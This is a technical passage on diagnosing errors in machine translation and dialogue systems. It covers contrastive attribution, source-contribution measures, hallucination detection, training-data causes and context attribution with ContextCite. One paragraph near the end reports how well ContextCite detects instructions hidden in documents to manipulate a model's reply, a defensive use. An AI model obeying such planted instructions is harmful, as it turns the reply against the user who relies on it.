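The error can start before the word that looks wrong. Suppose a system translates "The bank was muddy" into Spanish as "El banco estaba embarrado", using the word for a financial bank instead of "orilla", the word for a riverbank. "Orilla" is feminine, so the system had already made it very unlikely when it wrote the masculine article "El".

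Each kind of error calls for a different comparison:

| Error | What to compare | A cause to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | The wrong word and the right one | The clue in the source had too little effect |
| Omission | The output and a fuller translation | The missing source word had no effect, or the output ended too early |
| Addition | The output and a version without the extra words | The words already written led to the extra ones |
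| Wrong language | The first word in each language | The instruction or the examples in the prompt had too little effect |
| Detached text | The influence of the source and of the words already written | The source had little effect, or the training data contain bad pairs |

### Why the wrong word beat the right one

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give three ways to attribute a choice between two words to the input. The most direct one removes one input token at a time. If w is the wrong word, r is the right one and x is the input, the score of token xᵢ is

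S(xᵢ) = [ln P(w | x) − ln P(r | x)] − [ln P(w | x without xᵢ) − ln P(r | x without xᵢ)]

The first bracket is the wrong word's log-probability minus the right word's, and the second is the same difference without the token. A positive score means that the token made the wrong word more likely relative to the right one, and a negative score means the reverse. Yin and Neubig's formula uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The result is the same, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both words' scores and leaves their difference unchanged.

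In the invented Spanish example, "banco" scores 1.2 higher than "orilla" when each noun is scored together with its article. Masking "muddy" raises the lead to 1.3, so the score for "muddy" is 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1, which means the word slightly favoured "orilla". "Banco" was about 3.7 times as likely as "orilla" without "muddy" and 3.3 times as likely with it, so the model made almost no use of the one word that identifies the right sense.

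Further changes to the source can narrow down the cause. If replacing "bank" with "riverbank" makes "orilla" clearly more likely than "banco", the model can produce the right word, but "muddy" is too weak a clue. Adding an earlier sentence about fishing might then correct the translation. If "banco" is still more likely with "riverbank", the model gives it a high probability almost regardless of the source, and the next step is to check the training data.

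Removing each token in turn is slow for a long input, so Yin and Neubig's other two methods use gradients. One gives only the size of a token's effect, while the other also shows which word the token pushed the model towards.

Asking why a model chose one word instead of another separates reasons that ordinary attribution mixes together. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", attribution usually gives the highest score to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but does not explain the choice of verb. Asking why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it wrote "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop".

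Yin and Neubig also give five examples from a model that translates English into French. In one, the French version of "You cannot bring your dog here" has the formal "votre" for "your". An ordinary explanation highlights only English words, although English does not mark formality in "you". An explanation of why the model chose "votre" rather than the informal "ton" also highlights "Vous" and "pouvez", which the model had already written. If the formal register were wrong, the error to explain would be "Vous", and "votre" would follow from it. An investigator could test this by replacing "Vous ne pouvez pas" with "Tu ne peux pas" and checking whether the model continues with "ton".

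The translation examples are hand-picked and come without scores. For plain language models, Yin and Neubig tested whether the methods find the word that settles a point of grammar, such as the noun that decides between "himself" and "herself". They took the rank each method gave that word and scored the method by the average of 1 divided by the rank. With token removal on GPT-2, naming the alternative raised the score for these pronouns from 0.76 to 0.96. In one test where the deciding word came directly before the word to explain, naming the alternative lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.36. In most cases, the benefit of naming the alternative grew with the distance between the deciding word and the word to explain.

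Ten graduate students in machine learning then predicted which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% to 64.0% with ordinary explanations and 64.6% to 65.6% with contrastive ones. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right only 52.3% of the time with contrastive explanations, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result gives little reason to expect people to understand a model's mistakes from highlighted words alone, although someone investigating an error has a different task because they already know what the system wrote. The investigator should still test any cause that the highlighted words suggest.

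### Words that are missing

When a system omits a word, there is no output word to attribute. Suppose a system translates "How many girls are not in the girl scouts?" as "Wie viele Mädchen sind bei den Pfadfinderinnen?" Attribution may show that "not" had little influence on any of the German words, but it cannot show why the system left out "nicht".

The investigator therefore writes the fuller translation, "Wie viele Mädchen sind nicht bei den Pfadfinderinnen?", and has the model score it. The two versions first differ after "sind", where the system wrote "bei" instead of "nicht", so the investigator applies the contrastive formula there. If a system drops the last clause of a sentence, the investigator asks why it produced the end-of-translation marker instead of the first word of the missing clause.

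Comparing the model's probabilities for the two complete translations also helps. If the fuller, correct one has the higher probability, the system's search for a likely output missed it. The remedy is then a better search, and retraining the model would be wasted effort.

More often the shorter translation will score higher, partly just because it is shorter. To cancel this effect of length, the investigator deletes "not" from the English and scores the same two German sentences again. For example, if the shorter translation leads by 4.0 with "not" in the English and by 4.2 without it, the word had hardly any effect. If the lead instead grows from 4.0 to 11.0 when "not" is deleted, the word had a large effect but something else outweighed it, perhaps the German words before the point where the two translations differ.

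Explaining an addition instead means comparing the output with a version that leaves out the extra words. It also helps to know how much the source contributed to those words, since a model can generate a fluent phrase from the words it has already produced.

### Measuring the source's contribution

Source contribution is the share of a generated token's computation that comes from the source and not from the words already written. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, compute it with a method called ALTI+, which follows information through an encoder-decoder model layer by layer:

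1. Write each new state in a layer as a sum of vectors, one for each earlier state that fed into it.
2. Give each vector a share according to how close it comes to the sum.
3. Multiply the shares along every path through the layers, and add up the paths from each input token to the output.
4. Add up the results for all the source tokens.

For a new state s and the vectors v₁, v₂, … that make it up, the share of vⱼ is

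cⱼ = max(0, ‖s‖ − ‖s − vⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖s‖ − ‖s − vₖ‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Real states have hundreds of entries, but an invented state with two shows the arithmetic. Let s be (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1) from the source and (1, 1) from the words already written. The size of s is 6. The source vector is at a distance of 2 from s, which leaves 4, and the other vector is at a distance of 4, which leaves 2. The source's share is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

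The states of words already written can carry information from the source, because earlier layers mixed it in. Suppose that 30% of a state in the second layer comes directly from the source and 70% comes from the states of words already written, and that 40% of the information in those states came from the source. The source's total share is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. The encoder also mixes information across source tokens. In a German-English model that Ferrando and colleagues trained, only 41% of an encoder's final state came from the token at the same position, so a method that skipped the encoder would often attribute the output to the wrong source word.

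ALTI+ improves on reading off attention weights. In one layer of that model, its contributions matched word pairings marked by people more closely than attention did, with an error rate of 38.8% compared with 47.7%. Ferrando and colleagues recognise that such pairings test plausibility. They also explain why a lot of attention often goes to the marker at the end of the source. That marker contributes almost nothing, and attention to it rises when the output token depends on the words already written.

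A translation can be wrong even when its source contribution is high. For example, "banco" could be almost entirely due to the word "bank" and still be the wrong translation. ALTI+ also stops before the final step, in which the model turns its last state into a probability for every word, so it can't explain why the model chose one word over another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) addresses this by tracing each token's contribution to the difference between two words' logits. Its tests covered English grammar in language models such as GPT-2, not translation.

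### Translations detached from the source

A hallucination in translation is output content that the source does not support. In the worst case, the whole output is unrelated to the source, as when a sentence about the view from a window is translated as praise for friendly staff. An obvious explanation is that the model stopped using the source and continued from its own words. Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into the translation so far, and the source's contribution did drop. But the insertion may itself have reduced that contribution, so it is more important to find out what happens when a model hallucinates unprovoked.

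In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested whether source contribution can be used to detect hallucinations. They averaged it over all the tokens of each translation and treated a low average as a warning. Their data were 3,415 German-English translations from an encoder-decoder model, which ten detection methods had flagged as suspicious out of 1.8 million. Professional annotators found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors, and judged the rest correct. Dale and colleagues compared source contribution with the average log-probability, the quality estimator COMET-QE, and two outside models that compare the meaning of source and translation.

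The ranking score in the table is the percent chance that a random hallucination looks more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Signal | Fully detached: ranking | Fully detached: precision | All hallucinations: ranking | All hallucinations: precision |
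|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 93.5 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 13.9 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 98.7 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 12.5 |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 6.0 | 70.2 | 14.2 |
| LaBSE, similarity of meaning | 98.5 | 70.3 | 91.7 | 25.9 |
| XNLI, whether each text implies the other | 98.7 | 60.4 | 90.9 | 24.1 |

Source contribution was twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached translations, and it needed no outside model. For all hallucinations together, its precision was 12.5%, barely above the 9.5% expected from flagging translations at random. Dale and colleagues suggest that precision was low because averaging hides a few unsupported words among many supported ones. Someone investigating a single translation can avoid this by looking at the contribution for each token. Less severe errors had about the same source contributions as correct translations, so a normal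 value does not rule out an error like "banco".

The XNLI model was also good at flagging omissions, because a translation that leaves something out no longer implies the whole source. This makes the model a practical way to find the sentence in a long text where words are missing.

A second study contradicts the explanation that a model hallucinates because it relies less on the source. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) took English sentences that their model translated acceptably into Chinese, then misspelled words, capitalised words or put a random token at the front until the model hallucinated. After a few misspellings, for example, the model translated a sentence about Republicans Abroad as a notice about administrators' rights to delete comments. The method produced 2,200 pairs of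 a normal and a hallucinated translation. The source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1.

The source contributions were static in the hallucinations: the model kept drawing on much the same few source words, often at the beginning of the sentence, whereas in a normal translation it draws on different source words as it writes different output words. Xu and colleagues measure this with the cosine similarity between the contributions at neighbouring stretches of the output. For an invented source of two words, contributions of (0.5, 0.1) followed by (0.1, 0.5) have a similarity of 0.38, while (0.5, 0.1) twice in a row has a similarity of 1. The total from the source is 0.6 in every case, so the problem can't be detected from the total alone.

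To see whether this holds for unprovoked hallucinations, they trained a tiny classifier on provoked ones, using how static the contributions were and how much the first and last source words contributed. Annotators judged 408 English-Chinese and 423 German-English translations and found 111 and 189 detached hallucinations, respectively. The classifier's ranking scores were 96.5 for English-Chinese and 91.4 for German-English. Without the measure of how static the contributions were, the scores fell to 80.0 and 76.6.

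These test sets contained far more hallucinations than normal use would produce. Xu and colleagues therefore also translated 10,000 news sentences, and only 45% of the 20 most suspicious translations were hallucinations. When they required a second detector, based on sentence similarity, to agree, nine translations remained flagged, and 89% of those were hallucinations. The classifier could also miss hallucinations that began with rare or unknown source words.

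The two studies used different models, different ways of computing contributions and different hallucinations, and any of these could explain their disagreement. Both results make sense if a model can lose the content of the source in two ways, by continuing from its own words or by drawing on the same source words at every step. Low source contribution is then good evidence of detachment, but a normal level is not evidence against it. An investigator should look at the contribution of each source word to each output word, and check whether the pattern changes from one output word to the next.

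### Source contribution in language models

The source contribution figures above all come from encoder-decoder models trained only to translate. In a decoder-only language model, the remaining contribution may come from the instruction, the worked examples or the output so far. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) adapts ALTI to such models and measures the contribution of each part of this context. If the influence on a detached translation comes from a worked example, the model may have copied from it, and replacing the example would test this. If the influence comes from the output so far, the case resembles the hallucinations described earlier.

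*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) applies ALTI+ to hallucinated Chinese-English translations by a language model. In the hallucinated passages, either the source contributed less or certain words already written contributed unusually strongly. Increasing the model's attention to the source then produced translations that matched it. This also tests the explanation, because it changes the supposed cause. The evidence is a few selected examples, so it shows that the pattern occurs in language models but not how often.

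### Causes in the training data

Measuring source contribution shows what happens when a model hallucinates, but not why it hallucinates on a particular sentence. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) investigated two possible causes in the training data: memorised examples and badly matched sentence pairs.

A model has memorised a training pair if it translates that sentence well only when the pair is in its training data. For pair i and a measure of translation quality M,

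mem(i) = average M of models trained with i − average M of models trained without i

Raunak and colleagues trained ten German-English models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a set of 160,000. They took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, added each of 30 common words in turn to the front of every sentence, and counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. At least one of the 30 words caused a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. When they used a different quality measure for memorisation, the numbers were 42 and 2. With the crudest measure, which counts only exact matches, they were 8 and 4.

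The result explains why a harmless extra word can ruin a translation. If the model has learned a sentence as a whole, without learning how its parts correspond to those of the translation, changing the beginning may leave it with no basis for translating the sentence. The experiment tested only sentences from the training data, so it is most relevant when that data contains the failed source sentence or a very similar one. A developer can search the data for such a sentence, but an outsider can only add or remove a word and see whether the translation fails.

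For the second cause, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, in four patterns. The table gives each model's translation of a German sentence meaning "That is an unpleasant situation, which we want to avoid in future". The model without mismatched pairs translated it correctly.

| Mismatched pairs added | Output |
|---|---|
| 21,000 different German sentences, each with a different unrelated English one | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
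| 21 German sentences, each with one unrelated English sentence, repeated 1,000 times | "that is what she said." |
| 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different unrelated English ones | Text that repeats phrases about the US and the past |
| 21 English sentences, each with 1,000 different unrelated German ones | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |

The German test sentence was one of the 21 in the second and third patterns, so those two models had learned wrong translations for it. In the last pattern, the training data did not pair it with a wrong translation, and the line about the football player is probably one of the 21 English sentences repeated in that data. The kind of hallucination is therefore a clue to its origin. A fluent but irrelevant sentence suggests that an English text occurs many times in the data with different source sentences,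 and a developer can search for it word for word. Web collections could easily contain such a text, for example a cookie notice that a program has matched with the wrong pages.

Raunak and colleagues also found that hallucinations become more common when developers train one model on another's translations, as they often do to obtain more data. The faulty training pair may then be another system's output, so correcting the original data would not remove it.

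These experiments show what can cause a type of error. To find the examples behind one particular error, a developer can use influence functions or another method that attributes outputs to training data. These methods often disagree, so their results are best treated as a list of candidates. For a more direct check, the developer can compare how probable the wrong translation is under those of the ten models that were trained with a candidate pair and those trained without it. With only ten models the comparison would be rough, and for a large language model even ten training runs are infeasible. The developer can instead train the finished large model briefly on corrected versions of the candidate pairs and see whether the error disappears, though this shows that the correction works and not that those pairs originally caused the error.

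### Parts of a language model that control translation

Recent work has looked for the parts of a language model that enable it to translate. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units of the attention mechanism, each with its own weights. They split translation into two tasks, writing in the right language and keeping the meaning, and examined which heads matter for each.

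They gave open models five worked examples followed by a sentence to translate, then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. To remove the information about language, they replaced the translations in the examples with correct ones in various other languages. To remove the correspondence of meaning, they used random sentences in the right language. They then restored one head at a time to its average activity under the good examples and measured

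Δ = ln P(correct next token | spoiled examples, head restored) − ln P(correct next token | spoiled examples)

If restoring a head raised the probability of the correct token from 0.02 to 0.20, Δ would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Δ has to be measured at a token where the spoiled examples make a difference, so the researchers chose the position where the model's predictions changed most.

Across 20 translation directions, only five to ten attention heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. The heads for language and for meaning were mostly different. When the top 5% of each were combined, only 13% of the heads belonged to both groups. Adding the typical output of about 1% of the heads of each kind let a model translate without an instruction about as well as it normally did with one. Switching off the language heads left the model unable to write in the requested language.

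Lasnier and colleagues show where models represent the task, averaged over many sentences, which explains a general ability. Their method could also help explain a single translation in the wrong language. If adding the output of the language heads makes the model write the same content in the right language, the error probably came from those heads and not from how the model processed the meaning of the source. They did not test individual errors in this way.

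Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google, they found 1,004 features that were active in most translation prompts. They kept the 45 that had nearly the same effect on the model's state as others in their layer. Amplifying one of these, which they had found using only English-Chinese examples, reduced the hallucination rate in four languages:

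| English into | Normal rate | With the feature amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

Switching off the most consistent features in one late layer raised the hallucination rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points. Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge the outputs, and they count any unfaithful output as a hallucination, including an empty one, a refusal or text in the wrong language. The features therefore seem to control whether the model starts to translate, and they probably don't affect the choice between words such as "banco" and "orilla".

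This too is a general ability, but it comes closer to explaining a single error because a feature can be active for one input and not for another. Wu and colleagues train on inputs that fail to activate the features. If a model repeats the English instead of translating it, an investigator could check whether the features were active and then amplify them. If a translation then appears, the failure to start translating was probably the cause. However, more than half of the Chinese failures remained after amplification, so many must have other causes. The features also carried over to a larger Gemma model but not to Llama, so someone using a different kind of model would have to search for them again.

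### Languages that a model knows poorly

Some errors have less to do with a particular sentence than with the language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences for each. As a sign of how well a language is represented in a model, they used the token activation rate:

TAR = number of different tokens in a sample of the language / number of tokens in the model's vocabulary

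The Arabic sample used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen model's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in almost every model, and translation scores dropped for language pairs that included them. Across all language pairs, the correlation between the rate and the translation score ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 depending on the model, and was statistically significant for all but the model with the lowest correlation. Reasoning models wrote longer reasoning traces when translating into languages with low rates, but this improved the translations only for some of them.

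A low rate cannot explain one wrong word, because it is the same for every sentence in the language. It may not even cause the general weakness. Languages with few tokens in the vocabulary also tend to have little training data, which could account for both the few tokens and the weakness. The rate also doesn't explain why translations from Chinese into French scored lower than those from French into Italian, since all three languages have high rates. Qian and Scherrer attribute this gap to the differences between Chinese and French.

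To separate such causes, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages that no model can have seen. They asked GPT-5 and Gemma 3 models to translate between them, with the full grammar and vocabulary in the prompt. Because the grammar generates the correct answer, they could vary one property at a time and identify every error. GPT-5 was almost perfect with short sentences and tiny grammars, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards several thousand rules. Its accuracy also fell for sentences of more than 20 words. A different word order hardly affected accuracy. The hardest combination of verb systems was translating from a language whose verbs don't change with their subject into one whose verbs do.

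The most common errors were using the wrong word from the target vocabulary, making up a word, and leaving a source word untranslated. All the right words were in the prompt, so the models had failed to find or use them. These results again describe a general ability, but an investigator can use the same changes to test a single sentence in a poorly represented language, either by splitting a long sentence in two or by adding to the prompt only the dictionary entries it needs. If the right word appears with a short list of entries but not with the whole dictionary, the problem was looking the word up. If it appears with neither, the investigator can return to contrastive attribution to examine what favoured the wrong word.

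## Explaining a wrong reply in a dialogue system

Since many different replies to one message may be fine, the investigator has to decide what makes a reply wrong before asking why the system gave it. Take an invented assistant on a clinic's website that answers questions using a page of information about the clinic. Its replies can be wrong in four ways:

- A reply can contradict the conversation. A patient writes that she works every morning, and the assistant offers her an appointment at 9 a.m.
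- It can depart from a supplied document. The page gives 5 p.m. as the closing time on Fridays, and the assistant writes 6.
- It can state a falsehood. A patient asks when the clinic's founder was born, which the page doesn't mention, and the assistant makes up a year.
- It can miss the request. A patient asks how to cancel an appointment, and the assistant explains how to book one.

A reply can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. If the clinic now stays open until 6 on Fridays but nobody has updated the page, the reply "6" is true but doesn't match the page. The assistant was right by luck, and its failure to follow the page still needs explaining.

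The standard also determines which correct alternative to compare with the reply. If the reply gives the wrong closing time, the investigator asks why the system wrote "6" instead of "5". A reply that misses the request may not contain a single wrong word, so the investigator has to compare its opening with a different one, such as "To cancel" instead of "To book".

### Ignored, misused or never known

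The next step is to find out what happened to the information that a correct reply needed:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The system ignored information in its input | Delete or change the information | The reply stays the same |
| The system misused information in its input | Delete or change the information | The reply changes |
| The model never learned the fact, and the input doesn't contain it | Ask for the fact directly, in several wordings | The answers are wrong or disagree |

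The last cause is the hardest to establish, because deleting a fact from a model is harder than deleting a sentence from a page. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. If they differ, the answers are probably guesses. If the model answers the direct question correctly every time, it contains the fact but failed to use it in the reply.

In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models choose the right meaning of an ambiguous name. The models chose correctly only 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave too little information. The researchers conclude that a model may have the knowledge but apply it inconsistently. In an invented example, a model might have learned that a jaguar is a cat and that Jaguar makes cars, yet give a car's speed when asked about the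 animal's.

Adding the missing fact to the input is a good way to correct the reply, but it is a poor test of what caused the error. It would help both a model that never learned the founder's year of birth and one that learned it but failed to retrieve it.

### Deleting and shuffling the conversation

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) ran an early set of tests of how much dialogue systems use the conversation so far. They trained small models on four collections of conversations, then damaged the history in ten ways when testing them. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A model with a perplexity of 4 gives each token a probability of about 1/4 on average, so a rise in perplexity means the model gives the reply a lower probability. The table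 shows their results for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and for an older recurrent network with attention.

| Change to the history | Everyday talk, transformer | Everyday talk, recurrent | Restaurant booking, transformer | Restaurant booking, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 28.73 | 29.65 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Keep only the last turn | +3.28 | +4.76 | +4.06 | +9.14 |
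| Delete the last turn | +2.43 | +4.84 | +0.21 | +6.75 |
| Shuffle the turns | +0.82 | +2.54 | +0.38 | +41.21 |
| Shuffle the words in every turn | +0.15 | +2.82 | 0.00 | +0.25 |

Shuffling the words hardly affected the transformer and had surprisingly little effect on the recurrent network. In one conversation, where a shop assistant shows a customer some silk coats, the recurrent network replied "How much is it?" whether the words were in order or scrambled. Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models left much of the available information unused.

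That conclusion needs qualifying for restaurant bookings. When only the last turn of the dialogue was kept, the transformer's perplexity rose from 1.07 to 5.13, so its average token probability fell from about 0.93 to 0.19. The model relied heavily on the content of earlier turns, even though their order had little effect on it.

A reply may also stay the same after words are deleted from the input because it never depended on them. "How much is it?" suits almost any conversation in a shop. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that the system's output exactly matched the expected output in 78.6% of cases with one turn of history, 82.6% with two and 84.5% with four. Most of the examples did not need a second turn. An unchanged reply therefore suggests that the system ignored the deleted information only if a correct reply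 depends on that information.

Someone investigating a single reply can choose an edit that should change it. The assistant should not offer 9 a.m. to the patient who works every morning. If the investigator changes "morning" to "afternoon" and the assistant still offers 9 a.m., it is ignoring her working hours. This test also avoids another weakness of the 2019 tests, which, like LERG's, scored the human reply instead of the model's own.

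### Requests spread over several turns

Current models handle long conversations far better than those small networks, but they can still fail when a user reveals a request bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one detail per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 3 hours, and must then abandon that answer to reach the correct 5.

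The instructions covered programming, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. A small language model simulated the user, and each of 15 models acted as the assistant ten times for each instruction and condition. Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, dropped from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries and from 90.2 to 64.3 on arithmetic.

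The split wording was not the main cause, because models that received all the pieces as one list scored 95.1% of what they scored with the original instruction. The rules even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could try again after a wrong answer, and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct one.

Laban and colleagues separate two ways in which an average can fall. If S is the set of scores from ten runs on the same instruction, then

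aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by 16% when the request came in pieces, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on chance. A single correct reply after changing one turn is therefore weak evidence that the change made the difference, and an investigator should run both versions at least ten times. Unreliability remained around 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini even when they always chose the most likely token, because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

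Two further experiments help to separate ignored information from misused information:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final turn with all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

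Repeating the pieces helped, which suggests that the models had missed some of them. But in the last row, GPT-4o scored 14 points below the 90.9 it had scored with the list, even though the final message contained everything in that list. The earlier conversation must have caused that loss, most likely through the model's own replies. Laban and colleagues found that models propose complete answers too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier wrong attempts. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

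An investigator can run two tests when a reply goes wrong late in a conversation. The first is to put everything the user said into one message and start a new conversation. If the new reply is correct, the second is to keep the user's turns separate and delete only the assistant's replies. If the error disappears again, the system was probably following its own earlier mistake.

The experiment used simulated users and models from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may differ for real people and current systems. The cause is also disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what the user intends and how the model interprets it, and reports a method that greatly reduces the drop. The two explanations overlap, since both hold that the models mostly keep their ability to do the task,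 and wrong assumptions about missing details would be one form of this gap.

### Attributing a reply to supplied text

When the system has a document to draw on, the investigator can test the document sentence by sentence. Suppose that the clinic's page includes the phrases "weekdays until 6" and "Fridays until 5", and the assistant tells a patient that the clinic shuts at 6 on Friday. These invented figures show what happens to the token "6":

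| Text supplied | Log-probability of "6" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole page | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| The page without "Fridays until 5" | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| The page without "weekdays until 6" | −2.5 | 0.08 |

If the exception for Fridays had influenced the reply, deleting it should have made "6" more likely, but the probability of "6" did not change. Deleting the general rule made "6" ten times less likely. The model used the rule and ignored the exception, so this error involves both misused and ignored information.

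Next, deleting the rule tests whether the model can use the exception at all. If it then answers "5", it can, and the rule overrides the exception only when both are present. If it still doesn't answer "5", it may have failed to connect "Fridays" with the day in the question, particularly if the patient wrote "tomorrow".

Deleting one passage at a time becomes expensive with a long document, and it fails if the page gives the same rule twice, because either copy is enough. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once and work out their separate effects:

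1. Choose a random half or so of the document's sentences, delete the rest, and measure the probability that the model gives to its original statement. Repeat this 32 times or more.
2. Convert each probability p into log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's weight in that model as its score.

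With v₁ to v_d equal to 1 for the sentences that remain and 0 for those deleted, the linear model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

In the clinic example, the log-odds of "6" are 1.5 with the whole page and −2.4 without the rule. So if the effects of the rule and the exception add up, the rule would score about 3.9 and the exception 0.

This resembles the regression in SOCRAT, but it predicts a probability and has to manage with fewer runs than there are sentences. Ordinary regression can't find 98 separate weights from 32 runs. ContextCite uses LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

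the sum of squared prediction errors + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Most weights therefore become exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to find the two sentences that mattered among 98.

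Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on summaries and question answering with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. ContextCite did better than attention, gradients and similarity of meaning, even with only 32 runs. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama but did badly for Phi, which is another reason not to rely on attention.

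A score shows which text caused a statement, not whether the text supports it. The citations that many assistants print are meant to point to text that supports a statement, whether or not the model used it. For "6 on Friday", a search for supporting text should find nothing, while ContextCite would find the rule the model misapplied. Reading the highest-scoring sentences therefore separates three cases. If they support the statement, it has a basis in the document. If they influenced the statement but don't support it, the model probably misread them. If no sentence had much influence, the statement probably comes from training or is made up.

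Sentences are sometimes too large a unit. If the page said "We are open on weekdays until 6 and on Fridays until 5" in one sentence, that sentence would get a high score, but the score wouldn't show that the model had used only half of it. Splitting the text into phrases or words solves this, but the effects of single words depend more on each other. In the researchers' tests, the linear model predicted the effects of deleting words less accurately than the effects of deleting sentences.

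A high score can also expose an instruction hidden in a document to manipulate the reply. *ContextCite* states in its main text that the method ranked such instructions first more than 95% of the time. The appendix shows that this holds for Llama-3-8B, at about 99%, but not for Phi-3-mini, at 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for program-optimised attacks.

### Invented facts and familiar names

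Deleting text can't explain why the assistant made up a year of birth that appears nowhere on the page. According to one account of such errors, a chat model declines to answer by default, but an internal signal that a name is familiar suppresses this default. The model would then be most likely to make up an answer when the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact requested.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of this kind in small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features in the model's state at the end of each name, and scored each feature by

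separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The best feature for known names was active for "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best feature for unknown names, scored the opposite way, was active for "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and "20 Angry Men". Both features worked for all four types of name.

To test whether the features affect replies, Ferrando and colleagues changed the state x to x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. When they amplified the feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Amplifying the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson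 Brown.

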